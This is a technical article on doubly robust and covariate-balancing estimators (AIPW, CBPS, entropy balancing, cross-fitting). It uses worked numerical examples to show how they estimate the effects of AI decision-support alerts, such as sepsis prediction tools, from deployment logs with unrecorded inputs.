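# Doubly robust estimates of what AI decision support does in use, and the problem of unrecorded inputs

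## What is being measured, and what a deployment log contains

Doubly robust estimation is a family of statistical methods for estimating a treatment's effect from records in which the treatment was not randomly assigned. It uses one model to predict which cases receive the treatment and another to predict the outcome in each case. Under certain conditions, the estimate converges to the true effect if either model is correct. Covariate-balanced propensity scores are a related method that weights the records so that treated and untreated cases match, on average, in their recorded characteristics.

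Hospitals, courts and firms use AI systems that make recommendations while a person decides, and they log each case, which gives these methods plenty of data. A randomised trial of every such system would cost too much and take too long, so the log is often the best available evidence on whether the recommendations improve outcomes. But the guarantee depends on conditions about what the log contains, and an AI system can use information that is never logged. Before asking whether the guarantee still holds without that information, one has to establish which effect the log could be used to estimate.

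### One alert and its log entry

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis, a disordered and often fatal reaction to infection, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that every hour the system collects a patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medications, and computes the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. The hospital set the alert threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. Earlier work had found that about one in five alerts was correct at that setting.

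A score above the threshold does not produce an alert straight away. A nurse has to open the patient's chart first, and the alert stays off if staff have already started the standard sepsis treatment. The nurse then sees a warning with the model's main reasons and picks a reply: no infection suspected, treatment in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". Any of these replies blocks further alerts for that patient for 8 or 12 hours. An invented patient might leave this entry:

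| Field | Entry | Role in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known before the alert | Age 71, diabetes, heart rate 118, lactate 2.6 | Recorded covariates, X |
| Risk score | 0.64 | Output of the model |
| Threshold | 0.55 | Part of the deployed rule |
| Alert shown | Yes, at 14:07, when the nurse opened the chart | Recommendation, A = 1 |
| Nurse's reply | Will notify physician immediately | Human decision |
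| Outcome | Left hospital alive | Y = 0 (Y = 1 would be death) |

Because the scores arrive hourly, one visit can produce a dozen such rows, and the analyst has to decide what counts as a case. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, show that this is difficult because *t* predictions create 2^*t* possible alert histories, each with its own possible outcome, and any vital sign taken after an alert reflects what staff did about it. The simplest choice is one case per visit, with the covariates cut off at the first alert, or at a comparable hour for a patient who never had one, so that X excludes data such as a blood test that a physician ordered because of the alert.

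### Why alerted patients look worse off

Patients with alerts die more often than patients without them because the system is designed to flag sicker patients. This difference would exist even if every alert helped.

To separate selection from effect, statisticians give each case two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome if the alert appears, and Y(0), the outcome if it does not. Only one of them ever happens:

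Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0)

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 visits and 100 alerts. Of the 100 alerted patients, 10 would have died without an alert, and 8 die with it. Of the other 900 patients, 9 die. The death rate is 8% among the alerted and 1% among the rest, so a plain comparison makes the alert look lethal, at 7 extra deaths per hundred, when in fact it prevents 2 per hundred. The plain comparison adds the effect to a difference in how sick the groups were to begin with:

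E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + { E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] }

In percentage points, that is 7 = −2 + 9.

The standard remedy is to compare alerted patients with unalerted patients who had the same recorded covariates. This works under two assumptions, unconfoundedness and overlap. Unconfoundedness requires that, among patients with the same covariates X, the alert A is independent of the potential outcomes, or A ⊥ {Y(0), Y(1)} | X. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) explains that in medicine, the data must capture all the information clinicians use in choosing treatments. For an alert, the data must capture every input to the alert's score that bears on the outcome, along with whatever led the nurse to open the chart. Overlap requires that every kind of patient had some chance of an alert and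 some chance of none. This means 0 < e(x) < 1, where the propensity score e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x) is the probability of an alert for a patient with covariates x.

Overlap is hard to satisfy in alert systems. The alert threshold is fixed, so if the log recorded the score and nothing else mattered, e(x) would be 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, and no alerted patient could be matched to a similar unalerted one. COMPOSER avoids this only because a nurse has to open the chart, so two patients with the same high score can differ in whether anyone looked. That variation would be useful if nurses opened charts at random, but they probably open the charts of patients they are worried about, and the log may not record that worry.

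### Available, shown, followed

Studies of decision support report an "effect" for at least three different treatments, and a reader can easily take one for another.

Boussina and colleagues measured the effect of making a tool, COMPOSER, available in a hospital by comparing the 705 days before it went live with the 145 days after. In the later period, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died, compared with the 11.4% that a time-series model predicted without the tool. Every septic patient in the later period counts as treated, including those who never had an alert. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that came with the launch, such as staff training.

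A system can show a recommendation in some cases and withhold it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) introduced the first real-world field experiment of this kind. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a risk assessment and a recommendation in a random selection of cases when deciding whether to release arrestees before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an updated version of the data. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when it was withheld, and showing it raised the match by 5.6 percentage points. Showing the recommendation could affect outcomes only by changing the judge's decisions, and it changed few of them. The accuracy of the decisions did not significantly improve.

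A clinician also may or may not follow a recommendation. TREWS, another sepsis alert, is the best-known example. Its evaluation covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert had identified before antibiotics began, and mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower where clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. Because every patient had an alert (A = 1), the comparison cannot measure the alert's effect. It compares prompt responses with slow or absent ones, and clinicians presumably respond faster to some kinds of patient than to others. The 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* nevertheless takes the result as evidence that an alert can improve patients' outcomes, and a 2026 systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, discusses it alongside randomised trials in which only one group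 of patients had a sepsis tool.

The COMPOSER study also makes this kind of comparison. For an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify a physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Much of that gap may come from the nurse's judgement, which would have existed without any alert.

In a log analysis, the natural treatment is the recommendation shown, because it is the part the system controls, it varies from case to case, and the log records it.

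### The off-policy question

What a hospital wants to know is how much better its patients do under the deployed rule than they would if the system showed nothing. This is a problem in off-policy evaluation, which Taufiq defines as estimating the expected outcome under one decision rule from data gathered under another. The data come from the deployed rule, and the other rule is "never show an alert". Write V for the average outcome under a rule. Then

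V(deployed) − V(nothing) = E[Y] − E[Y(0)] = E[A·(Y(1) − Y(0))] = P(A = 1) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]

The value of the rule is the alert rate times the effect on the alerted cases. Unalerted patients do not affect this value because both rules treat them identically. Schuler and colleagues derive an equivalent expression for models that trigger interventions. In the invented hospital, the value is 0.10 × (−0.02) = −0.002, or two fewer deaths per 1,000 visits.

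The log shows that 8% of alerted patients died. The only missing quantity is E[Y(0) | A = 1], the 10% of these patients who would have died without the alert. Under the assumptions above, the analyst can estimate it by using unalerted patients with the same X to predict each alerted patient's outcome without an alert, then averaging the predictions. The augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) estimator refines this method. For this estimate, unconfoundedness need only hold for Y(0), and overlap only requires e(x) < 1, meaning that every kind of alerted patient could also have gone without an alert.

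Data from before launch have the opposite gap, because they record Y(0) for every patient and Y(1) for none. COMPOSER, for example, first ran in a silent mode, in which physicians reviewed its outputs and nurses saw no alerts. Schuler and colleagues show that such data put a ceiling on how many bad outcomes a model can prevent, which is the number that occur among the patients it would have flagged. In the invented hospital that ceiling is 10 deaths, and the alerts prevented 2.

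### Silence is not the same as no AI

The algebra treats Y(0) as a single number, which requires that one patient's outcome does not depend on who else had an alert. This assumption is called no interference and is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). There are good reasons to doubt it, and only under it are "no alert for this patient in a hospital that runs the AI" and "no AI in the hospital" the same thing.

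The absence of an alert can reassure a clinician. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists chest X-rays with fake AI results, some deliberately wrong. On four films that showed lung cancer, the radiologists failed to ask for a follow-up scan 2.7% of the time when they read alone. When the fake AI result was "Normal", that rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the result. The analysis covers only five radiologists, and the word "Normal" on a screen is a stronger signal than the absence of an alert. Still, Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues with a similar result. When computer-aided detection missed a cancer, 21% of readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it. In *AI assistance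 for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with 70% of the AI's false negatives, though some readers would surely have missed the same findings alone.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI Omission Trust" for reading a missing alert as an all-clear. They have not measured it, but they point out that the missed diagnosis is recorded as a clinician's oversight, with no trace of the AI. This trust also changes the baseline against which alerts are evaluated. If staff assume that a patient without an alert is safe, then an alerted patient's Y(0) in a running system is the outcome under false reassurance, which may be worse than the outcome in a hospital with no AI. If it is worse, comparing against Y(0) makes the alert look better than it is.

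Staff also respond to a tool differently as they gain experience with it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge whose willingness to follow a recommendation depends on earlier cases. In the simplest version, the judge follows the tool only if it has appeared in more than a fixed share of past cases. If that share is 60%, an experiment that shows the recommendation in every second case would find almost no effect, while showing it in every case would sway the judge each time the two disagreed. In another of their models, the judge pays less attention as high-risk flags accumulate, and in a third, as the tool makes more mistakes.

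Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, use such histories to define separate effects. The global effect compares help on every case so far with help on none. It is the sum of an immediate effect, from receiving help for the first time, and a habituation effect, from having had help on all the earlier cases too. The skilling effect compares people who lose the tool after long use with people who never had it. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

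In a hospital where the AI has run for months, all the staff are used to having its help, so the log can only be used to compare their decisions with and without that help on a given day. The difference is the global effect minus the skilling effect. Suppose clinicians decide correctly in 70% of cases if they have never used the tool, 74% with it, and 66% when they lose it. The tool adds 4 points over having no AI, but an estimate from the log will be 8 points, because half the apparent benefit comes from the tool making up for skill it eroded.

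It is unsettled whether using AI erodes skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy in centres that had adopted AI. In procedures done without it, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the AI arrived to 22.4% after, HMP Global Learning Network reported. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so heavier workload could explain the drop. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study, reaches the opposite conclusion about computer-aided colonoscopy. Wang and Baiocchi report that the Dane County trial's researchers tested for spillover between the judge's cases and found no evidence of it, but acknowledged that the test may have lacked the power to detect it.

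Limited attention can cause harm even if nobody learns or forgets anything. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 people who each request a service with probability 0.1, or 0.6 if an algorithm flags them. The algorithm ranks them perfectly by need and flags the top 40, which produces 30 requests on average. If the service has room for 10 people and picks among the requests at random, each request has about a one in three chance of success. An unflagged person's chance of getting the service drops from about 10% to about 3%, only because other people were flagged.

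Extending the example shows how this affects the formula. Need is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability that a person requires the service. With no algorithm, 5 of the 10 places go to people who require it. With flags, 7 do, so the true gain is 2. An analyst who compares flagged people with what would have happened to them without a flag, while everyone else's flags stayed in place, finds that a flag raises the chance of service by about 17 points. Multiplying that by the 40 flagged people and their average need of 0.8 gives a gain of 5.3, more than twice the true gain. With room for 40 requests, no one displaces anyone else, and both calculations give 16.

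Nurses receiving COMPOSER's alerts probably had some spare capacity to respond, since they averaged only 1.65 alerts each per month. A lower threshold would produce more alerts and reduce that capacity. Under Raji and Liu's capacity model, this would weaken the response to each alert, so the hospital could not estimate the value of a lower threshold by multiplying the old effect per alert by the higher alert rate.

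## How the estimators work when every input is recorded

Take a hospital whose patients differ in only one way that matters. Half of them have a danger sign, which a nurse has described in a note. The AI reads the note and shows an alert with probability 0.8 if the sign is present and 0.2 if it is absent. Without an alert, the risk of death is 0.30 for patients with the sign and 0.10 for the others. An alert lowers either risk by 0.05. The log holds the note, so the sign is one of the recorded covariates X, and among patients with the same X, chance alone decides who has an alert. In 1,000 visits the expected numbers are:

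| Patients | Visits | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, alert | 400 | 100 |
| Sign, no alert | 100 | 30 |
| No sign, alert | 100 | 5 |
| No sign, no alert | 400 | 40 |

Of the 500 alerted patients, 105 die (21%), and of the 500 unalerted patients, 70 die (14%). The plain comparison gives an alert effect of +0.07, but the true effect is −0.05. Alerts appear in half of the visits, so the deployed rule's overall effect is half as large, −0.025. In total, 175 patients die, compared with the 200 who would have died with no alerts.

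### Predicting outcomes and reweighting cases

Outcome regression fills in the missing potential outcomes with predictions. The analyst fits an outcome model m̂(A, X) to the log, uses it to predict every patient's risk with an alert and without one, and averages each set of predictions over all 1,000 patients. (A hat marks an estimate, so m̂ is the fitted model and m is the true one.) If the model includes the sign, the average risk is 0.15 with an alert and 0.20 without, a difference of −0.05. The predictions are least reliable for combinations of A and X that the log seldom contains. Here, the model has to estimate the no-alert risk for all 500 patients with the sign from the 100 of them who received no alert.

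Inverse-probability weighting needs no outcome model. It gives each patient a weight above 1, so that they also represent similar patients in the other group. An alerted patient with the sign had a 0.8 chance of an alert and counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, while an alerted patient without the sign counts as 1/0.2 = 5. After weighting, the 400 alerted patients with the sign and the 100 without it become two groups of 500, which is the mix in the whole hospital. Their weighted deaths are 100 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 150, or 0.15 per patient. The same calculation for unalerted patients gives 0.20. But the method depends entirely on the propensity scores. If the propensity model omits the note, every patient has an estimated score of 0.5 and a weight of 2, and the result is +0.07 again.

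### Adding the two together

Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) starts from the outcome model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them. For n cases, the estimated average outcome if every patient had an alert is

μ̂(1) = (1/n) Σ { m̂(1, Xᵢ) + [Aᵢ / ê(Xᵢ)] · [Yᵢ − m̂(1, Xᵢ)] }

and the estimated average if no patient had one is

μ̂(0) = (1/n) Σ { m̂(0, Xᵢ) + [(1 − Aᵢ) / (1 − ê(Xᵢ))] · [Yᵢ − m̂(0, Xᵢ)] }

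The estimated effect is μ̂(1) − μ̂(0). In each sum, the last bracket is the outcome model's error for a patient whose outcome is recorded in the log. The weight makes that error also count for similar patients whose outcome is not recorded.

A few lines of algebra give the error of the whole estimate. Consider patients with the same covariates, and write e for their true propensity score and m for their true average outcome with an alert. A fraction e of them have an alert, and unconfoundedness means that the outcomes of this fraction average m. The correction therefore averages (e/ê)(m − m̂). Adding the prediction m̂ and subtracting the truth m leaves

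m̂ + (e/ê)(m − m̂) − m = (e/ê − 1)(m − m̂) = (e − ê)(m − m̂)/ê

Averaged over all patients, the error in the treated mean is E[(e − ê)(m − m̂)/ê]. For each patient, this multiplies the propensity model's error, e − ê, by the outcome model's error, m − m̂. If either model is right, its error is zero for every patient and the other model's mistakes do not matter.

In the hospital, the four combinations of models give these results:

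| Propensity model | Outcome model | μ̂(1) | μ̂(0) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the note | Includes the note | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Includes the note | Omits the note | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Omits the note | Includes the note | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Omits the note | Omits the note | 0.21 | 0.14 | +0.07 |

An outcome model that omits the note predicts a risk of 0.21 for every alerted patient. It predicts 84 deaths among the 400 alerted patients with the sign, where 100 occurred, an error of +16. Among the 100 without the sign, it predicts 21 deaths, where 5 occurred, an error of −16. Correct weights turn these errors into +20 and −80, a net correction of −60 deaths per 1,000, which lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.15. When the propensity model omits the note instead, the weights are wrong, but the outcome model's errors average zero in both groups, so the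 correction is zero whatever the weights.

When both models omit the note, the error formula gives 0.3 × 0.04/0.5 = 0.024 for patients with the sign and (−0.3) × (−0.16)/0.5 = 0.096 for the others. The alert mean is therefore too high by the average of the two, 0.06, and the no-alert mean is too low by the same amount. Together these errors make the estimated effect 0.12 too high, which makes a benefit of 0.05 look like a harm of 0.07.

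To estimate the effect of the deployed rule, the analyst needs only μ̂(0), because the average outcome under that rule, 0.175, can be computed directly from the log. If at least one model is correct, the estimated effect is 0.175 − 0.20 = −0.025, or 25 deaths prevented per 1,000 visits. If both models are wrong, the estimate is 0.175 − 0.14 = +0.035, which wrongly implies that the rule causes 35 deaths per 1,000 visits.

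The product also helps when neither model is exactly right, which is usually the case. If the propensity scores are off by a tenth and the outcome predictions by a tenth, the error in the estimate is around a hundredth. But the propensity score ê is in the denominator, so the product can still be large where alerts are rare. Double robustness also concerns only the estimate itself. Peyrot, Porcher and Petit (2026) point out in *Choosing Covariate Balancing Methods for Causal Inference* that a confidence interval has to allow for the uncertainty in both fitted models, which double robustness does not guarantee.

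### From missing data to decision logs

Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao introduced the augmented estimator to this literature in 1994, in an article about regression when some explanatory variables are missing for some people. Their method also applies to treatment effects, because the potential outcome that did not happen is missing data too. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) traces the basic idea to a 1976 article on survey sampling by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. When some people do not answer a survey, a statistician can either model who answers or predict the missing answers from facts such as age and income. The doubly robust estimate does both. In 2001 Murphy, van der Laan and Robins applied the approach to rules for choosing medical treatments.

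Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought it to machine learning. They worked at Yahoo!, where a log shows whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement that appeared but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on another. For a new rule π that picks an action π(x) for each case, their estimate of its value averages

m̂(π(x), x) + [1 if the logged action equals π(x), otherwise 0] / p̂ · (Y − m̂(π(x), x))

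where p̂ is the estimated probability that the old rule took the logged action. Setting π to "never show an alert" makes this identical to μ̂(0).

Dudík and colleagues calculated the bias at any sample size without assuming that either model was right. Earlier analyses mostly described what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, or assumed a correct model. If the old rule does not change over time, the bias is E[Δδ], where Δ is the outcome model's error and δ = 1 − p/p̂ is the relative error in the probability. This is the product derived above in different notation. The bias is E[Δ] for outcome regression alone and E[mδ] for weighting alone. AIPW can therefore do worse than outcome regression alone when the two errors reinforce each other and δ is large.

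An internet company often has an advantage here because its system may choose an advertisement by a random draw and record the probability of each choice, the logged propensity. The 2014 paper calls this "perfect logging", and it makes δ zero however poor the outcome model is. But Dudík and colleagues say that engineering constraints make a perfect propensity estimate rare even in web search and advertising. The propensity is harder still to estimate for an alert like COMPOSER's, because the software does not control whether a nurse opens the chart.

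### Fitting the models on other cases

The error formula applies when ê and m̂ are fixed functions, chosen without using the cases in the average. Fitting them to those same cases breaks this condition, which can cause serious problems if the model is flexible. Suppose the outcome model is a large neural network that reproduces every outcome in its training data. Its errors on those cases are all zero, so the weighted correction is also zero and the AIPW estimate depends only on the network's predictions. Those predictions may be poor for the potential outcomes that are not in the log, and a correct propensity model can no longer compensate for their errors.

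Dudík and colleagues avoid this by fitting the models on one part of the data and computing the estimate on the other. Cross-fitting uses every case in the estimate while still predicting each case with models that were not fitted on it. The analyst divides the log into, for example, five parts, fits both models on four of them, and computes the AIPW terms for the fifth. The analyst repeats this with each part held out in turn, then averages the terms over the whole log. All visits by one patient belong in the same part, because otherwise a model can fit patterns specific to that patient and then be used to predict the patient's other visits.

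Cross-fitting also makes flexible models reasonable to use. These models can learn complicated patterns, but their errors shrink slowly as the sample size n grows. If each of the two models' errors shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), their product shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), as fast as the random error in an ordinary average.

### Extreme weights

In the invented hospital no weight exceeds 5. Suppose instead that the AI flags some very sick patients 98% of the time. An unalerted patient from this group has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, so in a log of 1,000 visits, one such patient's death adds 5 percentage points to a purely weighted estimate of the no-alert risk. AIPW applies the weight only to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome model's prediction. If the predicted risk of death was 0.6, the correction is 50 × 0.4 = 20 deaths, or 2 percentage points.

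Dudík and colleagues derive this advantage for the general case. The variance of weighting alone includes a term of about E[((1 − p)/p)·m²], where p is the chance that the old rule took the action of interest and m is the expected outcome. AIPW replaces m² with Δ², where Δ is the outcome model's error. A good outcome model therefore shrinks this term, but the factor (1 − p)/p remains, and at p = 0.02 it is 49. Randomness in the outcomes themselves adds more variance as p falls, and no outcome model can remove it.

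A common remedy is to cap the weights, which amounts to using a propensity score the analyst knows is wrong. Capping the weight of 50 at 10 treats a 0.02 chance of no alert as 0.10. By the error formula, the correction then removes only a fifth of the outcome model's error for these patients. *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation in General Action Spaces* (Sondhi, Arbour and Dimmery, 2020) describes two alternatives. Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights, which reduces variance but adds a small bias. The SWITCH estimator uses weights where they are moderate and the outcome model alone where they are too large. Both SWITCH and AIPW with capped weights rely more on the outcome model where the log has the least data to check it.

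### Choosing propensity scores for balance

The weights have to make the alerted and unalerted groups comparable. Ordinary logistic regression instead fits the propensity scores that best predict who had an alert, and a slightly wrong model can predict alerts well but leave the groups different. Analysts used to fit a model, check the balance between the groups, change the model and check again.

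Imai and Ratkovic (2014), in *Covariate balancing propensity score*, made the check part of the fitting. Under the true propensity score, any function f(X) of the recorded covariates has the same weighted average in both groups:

E[ A·f(X)/e(X) − (1 − A)·f(X)/(1 − e(X)) ] = 0

The analyst picks some functions, such as age, lactate and their squares, and chooses the coefficients of the propensity model so that the sample version of this equation holds for each of them. When there are as many equations as coefficients, the method is "just-identified" and normally balances the chosen functions exactly. This uses no outcome data, so the analyst can settle the weights before seeing any results.

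The over-identified version also keeps the equations of ordinary logistic regression. It therefore has more equations than coefficients, and generally no set of coefficients satisfies them all, so the method minimises a weighted sum of squared violations. The remaining violations provide a test of the propensity model. If the model is correct, they should be no larger than chance would produce, so large violations are evidence against it. Because the test may lack power, small violations are only weak evidence that the model is correct.

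The balancing equation follows from the definition of a propensity score and does not depend on unconfoundedness. Imai and Ratkovic note that the method will therefore improve balance on recorded covariates even when there are unmeasured confounders, though these may still bias the estimated effect. Good balance on the recorded covariates is not evidence that the log contains everything the AI used.

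Zhao (2016), in *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score by Tailored Loss Functions*, reached similar weights by changing the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises. Each choice of loss function balances the groups under a particular set of weights, and those weights determine which patients' average effect the analyst is estimating:

| Whose average effect | Weight if alerted | Weight if not alerted |
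|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) |
| Alerted patients | 1 | e/(1 − e) |
| Patients in proportion to e(1 − e) | 1 − e | e |

Ordinary logistic regression, in the last row, balances the covariates exactly, but under weights that emphasise patients who were about as likely to get an alert as not. An analyst who fits it and then applies the weights in the first row has balanced the covariates for a different question. A tailored loss also works with standard machine-learning tools, such as penalties and boosted trees, which can approximately balance hundreds of covariates at once.

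Sondhi and colleagues propose another way to compute the weights when a log has many possible actions or no clear rule for choosing them. They train a classifier to distinguish the logged pairs of case and action from the pairs the new rule would produce, and use the odds that a pair came from the new rule as its weight. In the invented hospital, "never show an alert" would produce 500 unalerted patients with the danger sign, and the log has 100 such patients. The classifier's odds for them are 5 to 1, which equals the weight 1/(1 − e) from a propensity model.

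### Matching each other or matching the whole sample

Imai and Ratkovic's equation makes the weighted groups match each other, but it does not make either group match the whole sample, which matters if some patients benefit more than others.

Suppose the alert lowers the risk of death by 0.09 for patients with the danger sign and by 0.01 for the rest, so the average reduction over all patients is still 0.05. The weights for alerted patients count each of the 100 unalerted patients with the sign as 4 patients and each of the 400 without it as 0.25. The sign is then present in 80% of each group, and the difference in risk of death between the groups is −0.074. This is the correct effect for alerted patients, but the effect for all patients is −0.05 because only half of them have the sign.

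Zhao's result has the same limit. It shows that balancing the two groups against each other removes the bias, whatever the propensity model, if the no-alert outcome is a linear combination of the balanced functions and the effect is the same for every patient. If the effect varies, the no-alert outcomes still cancel, but the estimate is the average effect in whatever mix of patients the weights produce.

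Fan, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Covariate Balancing Conditions in Propensity Score Estimation*, conclude that the original method is not doubly robust, and they add a second set of equations to make it so:

Σ (Aᵢ/ê(Xᵢ) − 1)·h(Xᵢ) = 0

This makes the weighted alerted group match the whole sample in the functions h, which should predict how much a patient benefits. The first set of equations balances the functions that predict the outcome without an alert. With both sets, and as many coefficients as equations, the estimate converges to the truth if either the propensity model is right or the chosen functions can express both the outcome without an alert and the benefit. Fan and colleagues also find that, for a patient who is unlikely to have an alert, it is most important to balance the functions that predict the outcome with an alert, because the log will probably lack that outcome.

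The R package *balnet* (Sverdrup and Hastie, 2026) weights each group separately to match the whole sample. It fits one propensity model to weight the alerted patients so that their covariate averages equal those of all patients, and a second model to do the same for the unalerted patients. A patient can therefore have two different estimated propensity scores, which is awkward if they are read as probabilities, but the scores are used to balance the covariates.

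Exact balance may be impossible with hundreds of covariates, or where few alerted patients have unalerted counterparts. balnet therefore adds a lasso penalty, a term that grows with the size of the coefficients. With a balancing loss, the penalty's value λ is the largest imbalance allowed in any covariate. balnet starts with λ at the largest imbalance before weighting and lowers it step by step. Sverdrup and Hastie's example has 141,780 patches of forest, each with 553 covariates, and 4,466 of the patches had burned at low intensity. Weighting the unburned patches to match the burned ones cut the largest difference from about 470 standard deviations to 0.05.

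Tighter balance concentrates the weight on fewer cases. balnet reports the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², as a percentage of the group. In the invented hospital, weights of 4 and 0.25 give the 500 unalerted patients an effective sample size of about 154.

To estimate the value of a deployed rule, only the unalerted patients need weights, which make them match the alerted patients, who are the target. Differences in benefit between patients do not matter here. Entropy balancing is one way to choose the weights. It keeps them as even as the balance conditions allow, and Zhao reports an earlier proof that it is doubly robust for this effect, though not for others. In the invented hospital, it gives the alerted patients a risk of death without alerts of (30 × 4 + 40 × 0.25)/500 = 0.26. If the benefit is 0.05 for everyone, their risk with alerts is 0.21. The rule's overall effect is half of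 the difference between these risks, or −0.025.

### Why an outcome model may add nothing

It seems natural to add an outcome model to balanced weights and gain a second layer of protection. If the weights match each group exactly to the whole sample, and the outcome model is linear in the balanced functions, nothing changes. Write wᵢ for the weight Aᵢ/ê(Xᵢ) and rearrange the AIPW formula:

μ̂(1) = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ + { (1/n) Σ m̂(1, Xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ·m̂(1, Xᵢ) }

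The bracket is the outcome model's average prediction in the whole sample minus its weighted average among alerted patients. A linear model's prediction is a sum of balanced functions, each multiplied by a coefficient. Each function's weighted average among alerted patients equals its average in the whole sample, so the bracket is zero whatever the coefficients are. The AIPW estimate therefore equals the weighted average of the outcomes. *Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies* (2023) proves the same identity for observational studies of several treatments at once.

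With balnet's approximate balance, the bracket is at most λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, so the outcome model makes only a small adjustment. The adjustment can be larger if the model includes something the weights did not balance, such as an interaction between age and lactate. If the weighted groups match each other but not the whole sample, a linear model that lets the benefit vary between patients can also change the estimate, by accounting for the difference between the groups' shared mix of patients and that of the whole sample.

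In *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression*, Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues (2023) study weights that are linear in the balanced functions, combined with outcome models that penalise their coefficients. They show that the combined estimate is a single linear regression, whose coefficients lie between those of the penalised model and those of ordinary least squares. When the weights balance exactly, it is ordinary least squares. A common way of tuning the weights can reduce the estimate to ordinary least squares without the analyst noticing, and it did so in their reanalysis of a well-known job-training dataset.

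If a balanced-weights estimate and an AIPW estimate use the same list of functions, they must agree, so their agreement is not additional evidence that either is right.

### When balance rescues a wrong propensity model

Balance can still make up for a badly wrong propensity model. Suppose a hospital records a severity score of 0, 1 or 2, with a third of its patients at each level. The risk of death without an alert is 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30, an average of 0.20. The AI alerts 20% of patients at the two lower levels and 80% at the top one. A logistic model with one coefficient for severity cannot reproduce that jump, however it is fitted:

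| | Severity 0 | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Estimated no-alert risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of an alert | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.185 |
| Balanced to the whole sample | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.200 |

The weighted estimate is exactly right in a large log even though the balanced propensity scores are wrong. The weights give unalerted patients the same average severity as the whole hospital, and risk rises in a straight line with severity, so average risk matches too. If the risks were 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, the true average would still be 0.20, but the same weights would give 0.188. An analyst who chooses what to balance is therefore making an assumption about the outcome, even without writing down an outcome model.

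In *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general condition for AIPW. Even if neither model's error is zero, the product of the two errors averages to zero whenever they are orthogonal, meaning that one is unrelated to the other across patients, after suitable weighting. Balancing equations make the weighted propensity error orthogonal to every function they balance. Therefore, even when both models are wrong, the estimate converges to the truth if the outcome model's weighted error is one of those functions or a linear combination of them.

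For the rule "never show an alert", the relevant quantity is ê(X)·[m(0, X) − m̂(0, X)]. The factor ê(X) appears because Zhang and colleagues balance the groups against each other. If each group is instead balanced to match the whole sample, the factor drops out, and the outcome model's error alone has to be a combination of the balanced functions. Balancing can then remove errors that the outcome model leaves. In the severity example with a jump in risk, an outcome model that gets the size of the jump right but the underlying slope wrong has an error that is linear in severity, and balancing average severity removes it.

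If there are more equations than coefficients, the fitting enforces only certain combinations of the equations, so the guarantee covers fewer functions than the analyst listed. Zhang and colleagues also choose the outcome model's coefficients to minimise variance instead of fitting the outcomes closely. Even a correctly specified outcome model may then get the wrong coefficients, so the usual second half of double robustness needs an extra balancing condition.

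Nobody can check the result's condition directly, because it involves the true outcome function. Zhang and colleagues show that when the condition nearly holds, the bias is at most the size of the weighted propensity error times the distance from the outcome error to the nearest function that the balancing enforces. Balancing more functions shortens that distance, but it also makes the weights less stable where overlap is poor.

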